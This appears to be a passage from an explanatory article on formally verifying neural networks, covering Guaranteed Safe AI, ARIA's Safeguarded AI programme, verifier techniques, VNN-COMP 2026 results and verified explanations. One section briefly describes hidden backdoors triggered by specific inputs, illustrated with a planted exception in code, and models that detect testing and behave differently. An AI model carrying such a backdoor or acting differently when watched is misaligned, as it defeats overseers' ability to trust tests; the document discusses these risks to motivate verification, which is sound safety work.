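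Another option is to write the specification in logic and use a second neural network for the concepts that are hard to define. An engineer could then prove that a car never drives towards anything the second network labels a pedestrian, but this guarantee is only as good as the labels. The whole system is sometimes easier to specify than its parts. For example, engineers who have a model of where people are can state that the car must keep a certain distance from every person, even though nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels.

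A system can meet its specification and still do harm. Suppose a bank proves that its lending network's decision never changes when only the applicant's gender entry changes. *Model checking deep neural networks* gives this kind of property as an example of safety. The network may still mark down applicants who have taken long breaks from work, most of whom are women with children. Women would then get fewer loans than men who are just as likely to repay, even though the proof is correct.

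Harm can also come from something the proof does not cover. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. In a rowhammer attack, for example, a program reads some rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. A proof about the software typically assumes that memory keeps whatever the program stores.

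### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues think that developers of dangerous AI systems should have to supply a quantitative safety guarantee, and that tests alone cannot provide one. They point out that evaluators studied ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Their alternative, which they call Guaranteed Safe AI, has three components.

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings.
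- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification if the world model is accurate.

With a world model, people can try to verify statements about outcomes, such as "the car does not hit anyone", rather than only statements about outputs, such as "the steering angle stays below five degrees". They do not have to understand the AI system itself, or even the proof, which a proof checker of a few hundred lines of code can confirm.

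Dalrymple and colleagues rate verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1, and automated search for inputs that cause failures is level 4. At level 9 the verifier gives a sound bound on the probability of failure, and at level 10 the proof is also short enough for people to read. They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. The world models in their proposal also vary, from an unreadable learned simulator to formally verified simplifications of the laws of physics. Where people are involved, the world model can list a set of things each person might do, and the verifier must then show that the system is safe for all of them.

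An imperfect world model weakens the guarantee by a calculable amount. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proven to meet its specification for n steps will do so in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, the guarantee is about 90% if ε is one in 10,000, and about 37% if ε is one in 1,000. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 1,000 steps in under two minutes, so the world model would have to be extremely accurate to give a useful guarantee over a long period.

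### The critics and the replies

Dickson (2024) doubts in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that anyone will have such a model soon. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The guarantee covered bugs in the code, but not a short circuit in the computer, let alone the whole landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and in one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

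Biology looks harder still. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of Dalrymple's co-authors, had suggested DNA synthesis machines proven unable to make anything dangerous. Dickson replies that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the whole body over years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one especially simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds likewise says the idea would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

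One reader objected that Dickson had picked an unnecessarily hard version of the problem, because Dalrymple and colleagues also mention machines that provably cannot synthesise *certain* pathogens. Proving that requires a list of forbidden sequences but no simulated bodies. The objection is fair, although such a machine could still produce a dangerous virus that is not on the list.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer more generally that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can predict the world well enough to carry out a dangerous plan, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. The first point is right, but the second is not enough to support a guarantee. The AI system can correct its plan as it unfolds and has to succeed only once, whereas a guarantee must hold for every plan. The system's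 model of the world might also be encoded in weights that nobody can read.

In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro replied to Dickson that physics already describes everyday phenomena completely, and that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be verified. But even with a perfect world model, someone would still have to write the specification. One programmer replied to Omohundro that people can prove a program will never run two motors in opposite directions, but asked how they would specify that it never sends a harmless-looking series of requests that triggers an unknown bug in a database server somewhere else. The specification would have to cover every way of harming every other system. Omohundro told another reader that he focuses on protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI. This narrower aim mostly avoids the programmer's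 objection, since the owner of a lock can specify what the lock must do. Dalrymple and colleagues add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do.

Dickson's last objection is that someone with a valid proof about a DNA synthesiser still has to know that the machine on the bench is the one the proof describes, with no defects or secret changes. This is harder for a chatbot user, who cannot inspect the machine at all.

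### Where the ARIA programme stands

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it and was its first director. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies the AI's actions.

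That plan has changed a great deal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme because general AI models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the abilities that a special team was going to develop. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, says in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that the £18 million for that part went to tools for writing and checking proofs. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

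The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA dropped a planned funding call for physical applications, though earlier projects of that kind can finish. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA announces eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. In a further call, ARIA seeks software with machine-checked proofs under stated assumptions, which a separate team will then attack. There is some precedent for success in an earlier US programme, where verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, including a helicopter.

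ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI progress, not to its critics. But it has moved to software, where the critics' objections are weakest because software is much easier to model than a human body. Ammann hopes to extend the methods to energy, transport and medical devices, but the programme is due to end in late 2027. She also acknowledges two of the difficulties above. As AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust depends on the specifications and assumptions, which people must still check. Anyone who receives a proof also needs a reason to believe that it applies to the system they are using.

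### Whether checking the reasoning adds anything to checking the outputs

A sceptic might say that there is no point in checking how a model produces its outputs, because only the outputs affect people. A simple case shows when this is right. Suppose two altimeters each report whole metres from 0 to 9,999, which gives 100 million possible pairs of readings, and two programs find the difference between the readings. One subtracts them and drops any minus sign. The other looks up a stored answer for each pair. Both programs are correct on all of the million random pairs that a tester tries.

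If the tester tries all 100 million pairs and finds no mistakes, the sceptic is right, and knowing the mechanism adds nothing to a claim about the outputs. As long as each program always gives the same answer to the same pair, the table is exactly as reliable as the subtraction, even if its entries were chosen at random and happened to be correct.

After only a million pairs, the test shows with 95% confidence that each program gets fewer than about three answers in a million wrong. But the table could still have around 300 wrong entries among its 100 million, and they could all be at low altitude, where a mistake matters most. Its correct entries don't guarantee that the others are correct. Someone who can read the subtraction program, however, can prove that it handles the remaining 99 million pairs correctly, because it treats them all in the same way.

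The reader has to know the whole mechanism for this. A program might subtract in every case except one:

```
def altimeter_gap(left, right):
    if left == 4721 and right == 88:
        return 0
    return abs(left - right)
```

A researcher who found the subtraction inside a network but missed the exception would have good evidence about most untested pairs, but no proof covering all of them. Someone can also plant such an exception deliberately. Dalrymple and colleagues cite backdoors, hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input, which are cryptographically hard to detect without knowing that input. They also worry about a model that recognises when it is being tested and behaves differently afterwards. More tests of the same kind would not expose such a model, but evidence about its mechanism might.

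Knowing how a system works can also strengthen a statistical claim about it. If a car has two detectors that each miss one pedestrian in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in a million. Engineers could support this figure with a few thousand tests of each detector, whereas testing the pair directly would take millions. But independence is a claim about how the detectors work, and it is false if fog makes them both fail.

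Most networks have too many possible inputs to test them all. An image the size of an MNIST digit has 784 pixels, each with 256 brightness levels, so there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images. A proof can cover a vast set of inputs without testing each one, as the proof for the two-unit distance network did for every pair of numbers. That proof used the network's weights, so in one sense it relied on the mechanism, but it did not require anyone to know that the network computes a distance. A program with no built-in information about distances or digits can carry out proofs of this kind on much larger networks.

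## Proving what a network will output

A program that carries out such proofs is a verifier. Its user supplies a network f, a condition P on the inputs and a condition Q that describes unsafe outputs, and the verifier tries to show that

no input x satisfies both P(x) and Q(f(x))

An input that satisfies both P and Q is a counterexample, and finding one disproves the property. For the digit classifier, P is the limit of 0.01 per pixel, and Q is the condition that some digit other than 7 scores at least as high as 7 does. A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample.

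The two-unit distance network, with h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1) and y = h1 + h2, is small enough to show the main methods by hand. Let P be the condition that x1 and x2 both lie between 0 and 1, and let Q be the condition that y > 1. The verifier then has to prove that y ≤ 1 whenever P holds.

### Following ranges through the layers

The basic technique is bound propagation, which starts from the range of each input and works out a range for each unit in turn. Its simplest form is interval arithmetic. Here x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so h1 lies between 0 and 1. The same holds for h2, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the property, because interval arithmetic treats the two units as if they were unrelated. They can't both output 1 at once, as y = 2 would require, because h1 outputs 1 only when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, and h2 only when x1 = 0 and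 x2 = 1.

Splitting the problem into two cases restores the connection. If x1 ≥ x2, then h2 = 0 and y = x1 − x2, which is at most 1. If x1 < x2, then h1 = 0 and y = x2 − x1, which is also at most 1. Every input falls into one of the two cases, so the property holds.

Another way to keep the connection is linear relaxation, which encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. Write z for the total that goes into the ReLU, and suppose z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u. Then

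αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. With l = −1 and u = 1, it gives h1 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 and h2 ≤ (x2 − x1 + 1)/2. When the verifier adds these, x1 and x2 cancel and y ≤ 1 follows without any splitting.

The lines are still approximations, and they are too loose to prove a slightly harder property, that y never exceeds the larger of x1 and x2. At x1 = x2 = 0.5, the upper lines allow y to be as high as 1, although the true output is 0, so the verifier cannot rule out a violation. Splitting the problem into two cases again proves the property, because y is either x1 − x2, which is at most x1, or x2 − x1, which is at most x2.

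### Branch-and-bound

Branch-and-bound combines the quickly computed bounds with splitting the problem into cases. The verifier first bounds the output over the whole input set. If the bounds don't rule out an unsafe output and a quick search finds no counterexample, it picks a unit and creates two cases, one where that unit's total is positive and one where it is not. The ReLU is a straight line in each case, so the new bounds are tighter. The verifier drops every case where the bounds rule out an unsafe output and keeps splitting the rest. For a network with few inputs, it can instead split the range of an input in half.

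α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, works in this way and handles many cases in parallel on a graphics processor. It won the field's annual contest, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

The α in α,β-CROWN is the slope of the lower line, which the verifier can choose separately for each unit. Suppose the distance network's output were h1 − h2. An upper bound on this output needs a lower line for h2, and the bound is 2 with α = 1 but 1 with α = 0. The verifier improves the slopes in small gradient steps, much as training adjusts weights. Since every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, stopping early makes the bound looser but never wrong.

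The β brings the condition of a split into the calculation. In the case x1 ≥ x2, the expression x2 − x1 is at most 0, but the ranges of x1 and x2 alone would allow 1. For any β ≥ 0, β(x1 − x2) is not negative in this case, so adding it never lowers the expression, and any upper bound on the sum is also an upper bound on the expression. With β = 1 the sum is exactly 0, which lowers the bound from 1 to 0.

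Branch-and-bound can produce too many cases to check, because each split can double the number. A network with 300 ReLU units has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive units. In practice a verifier checks far fewer, because over a small input set many units are always active or always inactive and need no split. The difficulty therefore depends on both the function a network computes and the weights that express it. The program ReluSplitter can turn easy test problems into hard ones by rewriting a network so that it has more units that can switch but gives exactly the same outputs.

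### Why some networks must be hard

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that deciding whether a property of a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. But a method that could quickly decide, for every network, whether a counterexample exists would also quickly solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast general method.

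One of those problems is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false makes a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c" all true. To turn it into a verification problem, write 1 for true and 0 for false, and give each clause a unit. The unit for the example is

ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

which is 0 if at least one part of the clause is true and 1 if none is. Let the first output, y1, be 1 minus the sum of these units, so that y1 = 1 only when every clause is true. The inputs could also take values such as 0.5, so the second output, y2, adds up x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the inputs. This expression is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. An input with y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0 therefore exists exactly when the clauses have a solution.

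The theorem concerns the worst case, and a trained network may be much easier to verify. Even networks built to be hard are sometimes manageable. One set of problems in the 2026 contest encoded 100 random 3-SAT formulas in this general way, with up to 100 variables, and four verifiers settled every one.

### The aircraft study

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on ACAS Xu, an experimental system that advises drones on how to avoid other aircraft. Engineers had trained 45 small networks to replace a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. Each network has 300 units in six layers. Its five inputs describe the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft, and its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

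One of the ten properties requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 when the other aircraft is at least about 56,000 feet away and moving at no more than 60 feet per second, while the drone flies at 1,145 feet per second or faster. The property covers every relative direction and heading, so its input set is far larger than the neighbourhood of one recorded encounter.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities, and splits a ReLU only after trying repairs that take less computation. It took between seconds and days on these properties, and some runs did not finish. In the 2026 contest, α,β-CROWN and two other verifiers settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a 116-second limit for each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to 47.

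### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. In 2026 the main track had 3,373 instances, grouped into 24 sets of related problems called benchmarks. The networks included image classifiers, aircraft controllers and a malware detector. A benchmark entered the main track if at least half of the participants voted for it, and six other benchmarks formed an extended track. The organisers ran the verifiers themselves, on rented machines of equal cost.

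A verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets none for running out of time, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best verifier on each benchmark gets 100, which stops large benchmarks from dominating the total.

α,β-CROWN came first among 13 verifiers with 2,344 of a possible 2,400. It settled 3,164 instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This share partly reflects a single benchmark of 1,080 very easy networks-and-sentences problems, described below, all of which it solved. Without them it settled 91%. Its team had also proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 benchmarks, though for some of these it removed the instances that an early version of its own method could prove easily.

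Vibecheck came a close second, with 3,108 instances. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Another newcomer, SuperSimple, shows how much splitting contributes, because it searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, close to the winner's total, but only 544 proofs. Some of that gap comes from benchmarks on which it settled no instances.

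Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, give the figures for the previous year, when α,β-CROWN also won. Here is what it settled on five benchmarks that featured in both contests:

| Benchmark | Parameters | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
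| Image classifier for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 | 177 of 200 |
| Power-grid models | 4,000 to 680,000 | 63 of 69 | 68 of 69 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 of 200 | 123 of 200 |

Instances can change from year to year, so a difference of two or three means little. The gain on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, is substantial, but results on vision transformers have not improved. The field has broadened more than its results have improved. The number of verifiers rose from seven to 13, and a new file format lets a specification refer to several networks or several runs of one network. Engineers can now directly specify that a larger input must never produce a smaller output, a property that requires comparing two runs.

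VGG-16, the largest network in the contest, classifies photographs described by 150,528 numbers. Its 18 specifications range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all of them. α,β-CROWN proved all 18. Three of the proofs took more than 17 minutes each, and nearly all the others took less than half a minute. Network size cannot explain the difference, because every proof was about the same network.

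The vision transformers classify small photographs using attention layers, like those in language models. The two networks have only two or three layers and label about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly. Each specification allows every colour value in a picture to change by at most 1/255, one step of brightness. α,β-CROWN settled 123 of the 200 instances and Vibecheck 111, but a verifier called ACT reported proofs of all 200, taking about a second each. No other verifier contradicted ACT, but this is weak evidence that its proofs are correct. The organisers usually do not know the right answer and reject a proof only when another verifier produces a counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had removed most pictures for which they could find one. The designers warn that the benchmark may fail to expose an unsound verifier for this reason. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other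 benchmarks.

NeuralSAT, which came fourth, also received penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, 94 in total, and even α,β-CROWN received one. Even when a method is sound, the program that implements it can have a bug. To catch such errors, some researchers make their verifiers write out each proof in full, so that a separate and much simpler program can check it. Ladner and colleagues hope to require this eventually, but for now users have to trust the verifier's code.

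### Proofs about real numbers and networks that round

A verifier usually proves properties of an idealized network that computes with exact real numbers. A computer rounds after almost every step, so the result can depend on the order of the steps. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different processors add numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different scores for the same picture on two machines. If the two highest scores are nearly equal, the label may change.

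In 2025, the contest's organisers found counterexamples that violated a specification on one machine but not on another. They scored the contest twice, once exactly and once accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by up to a millionth. Under exact scoring, the verifier NNV won the CIFAR-100 benchmark with 190 proofs. With the tolerance, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong, and its score fell from 100 to zero.

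A tolerance in checking counterexamples can be unfair to a verifier whose proof is correct. If the specification allows a pixel to change by up to 0.01 and the judges accept a counterexample with a change of 0.010001, they are testing a slightly looser property. A counterexample to that property can exist even when the verifier has correctly proved the original one.

Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample must meet the input condition exactly. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the output violates the specification without any tolerance, the counterexample overturns any opposing proof. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the verifier that found the counterexample still earns full points, but the opposing proof is not overturned. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the scoring repeatable but does not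 settle which result is correct in borderline cases, since the reference run also rounds.

For a network in use, an engineer can allow for rounding by proving that the score for 7 is at least 0.001 higher than every other score, and separately showing that rounding shifts each score by less than 0.0005. The verifier's own arithmetic also rounds, so it needs similar care. PyRAT, which came third, is designed to keep its bounds valid despite rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

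### Guarantees with a stated probability

Randomized smoothing avoids following a network's calculations altogether, at the price of a small chance of error. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The user adds random noise to a picture many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes the most common label as the answer. If that label comes up with probability at least p, which must exceed one half, then no change to the picture shorter than

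R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each input, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard bell curve has a share p of its area. The formula works because a small change to the picture only shifts the cloud of noisy copies slightly. The old and new clouds overlap so much that the probability of any label cannot change abruptly.

Nobody knows p exactly, so the user estimates it from samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.25, the radius R is then about 0.62. For a picture made of 3,072 numbers, this radius covers changing every number at once by up to 2.8/255.

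The method needs no access to the weights and works for a network of any size that can classify noisy pictures. But the guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the original network, which may still fail on a single run. Each guarantee requires a thousand or more runs, and stronger noise extends the radius but makes the answers less accurate. For VGG-16's larger pictures, a radius of 0.62 allows every number to change at once by only 0.4/255, less than one step of brightness.

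### How far the proofs reach

A proof for one of the vision transformers covers about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ variants of a picture if each of the picture's 3,072 colour values can stay the same or move one step up or down. There are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible pictures of that size, however, and the proof does not cover a photograph taken a second later from a slightly different angle. *Verifying Explanations for Neural Networks*, a University of Waterloo thesis, calls verified regions "minuscule compared to the whole input space" and attributes this partly to the specification. Faster verifiers would not remove that limit, because as the tolerance grows, the region eventually includes pictures that should have a different label. The regions around a 7 and a 1, for example, would both come to include the same plain grey image, which cannot be both digits.

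Proofs can cover much more when a network has only a few meaningful inputs. The ACAS Xu property holds for whole ranges of distance and speed. Another benchmark tests whether a controller stays safe from every state within given limits, where each state is described by two to six numbers. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 problems in that benchmark, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. In such cases the main doubt is whether the network's inputs describe the real aircraft correctly.

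Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. One new benchmark uses networks that researchers trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For changes of up to 2/255, one of them labels 84% of test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN can prove for 66% that no such change alters the correct label. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures are 57% and 35%. Ordinary networks label more than 95% correctly. Even though the benchmark's six networks were trained to be easier to verify, α,β-CROWN failed to settle about 5% of 60,000 problems drawn from them within 1,000 seconds each.

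Attention layers make verification harder, even in small networks, because both the weights and the contents they mix depend on the input. The weights always add up to 1, but interval arithmetic ignores this link between them. Suppose a layer mixes two contents that both equal 5, and each weight can lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8. The result is always 5, but interval arithmetic gives a range from 2 to 8. Linear relaxation recovers some of the lost precision. Splitting helps less than it does with a ReLU, because one split makes a ReLU exactly linear but only slightly flattens the curves in an attention layer.

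The contest results fit this account. α,β-CROWN settled 62% of the vision-transformer instances. For the CIFAR-100 classifiers, which have no attention layers, it proved 76% of the instances for which it found no counterexample, even though these networks have many more layers than the vision transformers and at least 30 times as many parameters. Both benchmarks had a 100-second limit and left out instances that simple linear bounds could prove. The comparison is not controlled, because the networks also differ in their training and tasks.

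Size makes verification harder too. The slack in each layer's bounds feeds into the next, and if every layer doubled it, 60 layers would multiply it by about 10¹⁸. Larger networks also tend to have more units that can switch. In *Formal XAI*, a talk on using verifiers to compute explanations, Bassan estimates that verifiers can handle networks of about 10 million neurons but still cannot be applied to state-of-the-art models. That estimate is consistent with the contest, since VGG-16 has about 13.6 million units. A trillion-parameter language model would have about 7,000 times as many parameters as VGG-16, and attention layers throughout.

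Nobody can yet verify a whole frontier language model, and text creates a further problem because it has no obvious equivalent of a small change in brightness. The benchmark that supplies 1,080 of the contest's instances uses sentences such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, along with variants of each that have typing errors, changed words or new phrasing. A language model turned every variant into a list of 30 numbers, and the specification covers the smallest box that contains all the lists for one sentence. The network being verified is a classifier with 128 hidden units that takes these numbers as input, so the proof does not cover the language model. A new paraphrase might fall outside the box, and many points inside it may not correspond to any sentence, including some of the 662 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found.

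Some researchers therefore apply verifiers to something smaller than a full language model, such as the part that produces one behaviour or a simpler network trained to imitate it.

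## Explaining a decision by its input features

The most common way to explain a single decision is to name the input features that led to it, such as an applicant's debts or the pixels around a dog's ears. A feature is one measured quantity in the input. Some methods give every feature a score, which is quick to compute but comes without a proof. Others look for a set of features that is enough to determine the decision, and use a verifier to prove that it is.

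### Scoring each input

A gradient map uses the same kind of slope as training does, but for the inputs instead of the weights. It is a heat map of how steeply the score for "wolf" rises as each pixel gets brighter. A variant called integrated gradients starts from a baseline input, such as a black picture, and moves in a straight line to the real input. It averages each feature's slope along the way and multiplies that average by how much the feature changed.

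LIME needs no access to the weights. It makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by greying out patches of a photograph, and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear model to the results, counting copies closer to the original more heavily, and uses that linear model's coefficients as the scores.

SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who cooperate. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, give the standard formula. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in a set S keep their actual values and the others take random values from the data. With n features, the score of feature i is

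φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. In other words, someone reveals the features one at a time in random order, and φᵢ is the average jump in the expected output when feature i appears. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output.

### A majority vote of three bits

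Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least two of three bits are 1, and the input is (1, 1, 1). Two ReLU units are enough to build this model. If s is the sum of the bits, the output is ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(s − 2).

The SHAP calculation here treats each unknown bit as equally likely to be 0 or 1. The expected output is 1/2 when no bit is known, 3/4 when one bit is known to be 1, and 1 when two bits are known to be 1. The first and second bits revealed therefore add 1/4 each, and the third adds nothing. Each bit is equally likely to be revealed first, second or third, so its SHAP score is (1/4 + 1/4 + 0)/3 = 1/6.

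A sufficient reason is a set of features that settles the output by itself. Here any two bits are a sufficient reason, because two ones make a majority whatever the third bit is. The other methods give different answers again:

| Method | Result for (1, 1, 1) | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 for each bit | Effect of a tiny change in one bit |
| LIME, all eight inputs weighted equally | 1/2 for each bit | Slope of the best-fitting linear model |
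| Integrated gradients from (0, 0, 0) | 1/3 for each bit | Share of the difference from the baseline |
| SHAP, random bits | 1/6 for each bit | Share of the difference from the average |
| Sufficient reason | Any two bits | What guarantees the output |

None of these results is a mistake. The gradient is zero because losing part of one vote leaves the majority intact. LIME's scores would also be zero if LIME counted only the original input and the copies with one changed bit, since the output is 1 for all of them.

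SHAP scores do not determine the sufficient reasons. Suppose a second model outputs 1 when the number of ones is odd. For the input (1, 1, 1), its expected output stays at 1/2 until the last bit is known, then jumps to 1. Each bit comes last in a third of the orderings, so each again scores 1/6. But no two bits are sufficient, because changing the third always changes the output. Conversely, if each bit in the data is 1 with probability 0.9, the majority model's SHAP scores fall to about 0.009, while its sufficient reasons stay the same.

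### Sufficient and contrastive explanations

The formal definition needs a set Ω of allowed inputs, which contains the actual input x. A set of features S is a sufficient explanation of the output f(x) if

for every z in Ω with zᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S:  f(z) = f(x)

Researchers also call this an abductive explanation, usually when no feature in it is redundant. It guarantees the same decision for every allowed value of the remaining features. The complete input always satisfies the definition, so the aim is to find a small set, ideally the smallest. Most methods find a set that stops being sufficient if any one feature is removed, though it may not be the smallest.

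A sufficient explanation can have no redundant features and still not be the smallest. Suppose a bank lends to anyone who has a high income, or who has both a good payment record and a guarantor. For an applicant with all three, income alone is a sufficient explanation, and so is the payment record together with the guarantor. The second explanation has no redundant features, because neither the record nor the guarantor is enough alone, but it is larger than the first.

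A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values someone could change to get a different output. The survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) describes it as an answer to "why not?" rather than "why?". The applicant would lose the loan by losing the high income and either the good record or the guarantor. For a refused applicant, a contrastive explanation identifies what would have to change, which is close to what the EU's highest court suggested a company might tell people.

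The two kinds of explanation determine each other. A sufficient set must share at least one feature with every contrastive set, since otherwise someone could change the output while keeping the whole sufficient set fixed. Conversely, any set that overlaps with every contrastive set is sufficient, because every change of output must alter one of its features. In the example, the sufficient explanations {income} and {record, guarantor} are exactly the minimal sets that overlap with both {income, record} and {income, guarantor}. Ignatiev's *Towards Trustable Explainable AI* describes this duality and how researchers can use it to compute adversarial inputs from explanations and explanations from adversarial inputs.

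### How VeriX finds a sufficient set

*VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) uses a verifier to find such sets for neural networks. Its program goes through the features one by one. For each feature, the verifier checks whether the output can change when that feature and all those already set free vary by up to a limit ε while the others stay fixed. If the verifier proves that the output cannot change, the program sets the feature free. Otherwise, the program adds the feature to the explanation, along with the verifier's counterexample.

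For the majority vote, the program first frees bit 1, because bits 2 and 3 still form a majority. It then tries to free bit 2 as well, but the verifier finds the counterexample (0, 0, 1). Freeing bit 3 fails in the same way, so the explanation is bits 2 and 3. If the program started with bit 3, it would return bits 1 and 2. Wu and colleagues therefore start with the features to which the network seems least sensitive, which tends to produce smaller sets.

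Wu and colleagues' explanation for a handwritten 2 includes some of the dark background as well as the white stroke. They suggest that certain pixels have to be dark for the network to rule out a 0 or a 3. A method that highlights only the most prominent parts of a picture would miss those dark pixels.

### How far the methods scale

A picture with 784 pixels needs up to 784 queries, each of which may be slow. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the queries by merging units that behave alike. The smaller network outputs ranges guaranteed to contain the original network's scores, so any set sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If the ranges are too wide to decide, the program splits some merged units and tries again. The average time per picture fell from 208 to 122 seconds on MNIST, and from about six and a half hours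 to under three on GTSRB, a collection of traffic sign pictures.

Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, free many features at once. This is risky, since each bit of the majority vote can vary safely by itself but no two can vary together. Their program uses linear bounds to calculate the most that each pixel could reduce the network's lead for the correct class, and frees a group only if the combined reduction cannot use up the lead. It then recomputes the bounds and looks for more. Here is how it compares with VeriX+, a faster successor to VeriX, when both continue until no pixel in the explanation is redundant:

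| Network | Features in explanation: VeriX+ | FAME, then VeriX+ | Time: VeriX+ | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, two hidden layers of 10 units | 280 | 224 | 14 s | 14 s |
| Digits, small convolutional | 160 | 114 | 57 s | 34 s |
| Traffic signs, two hidden layers of 10 units | 313 | 333 | 56 s | 9 s |
| Traffic signs, small convolutional | 338 | 322 | 185 s | 138 s |

The explanations are smaller for three of the four networks, but these networks are tiny. The largest that Boumazouza and colleagues tried was ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 classifier with two residual blocks. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory on it. A single round of their own method freed fewer than six of 1,024 pixels on average, while repeated rounds freed 476 and took 32 minutes per picture on a data-centre processor. They report a lower average of 241 freed pixels for the complete procedure. Even with 476 pixels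 freed, the explanation contains more than half of the picture, and it may include redundant pixels.

Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, compute explanations for networks with up to 14 hidden layers of 50 units. In one version, they fix every unit as active or inactive, as it is for the actual input, which makes the network linear. The explanation then has to include the condition that the units stay in those states. Their explanations are formulas that can relate features to each other, much as "x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2" covers all three sufficient reasons of the majority vote, but for real networks a formula can take up megabytes.

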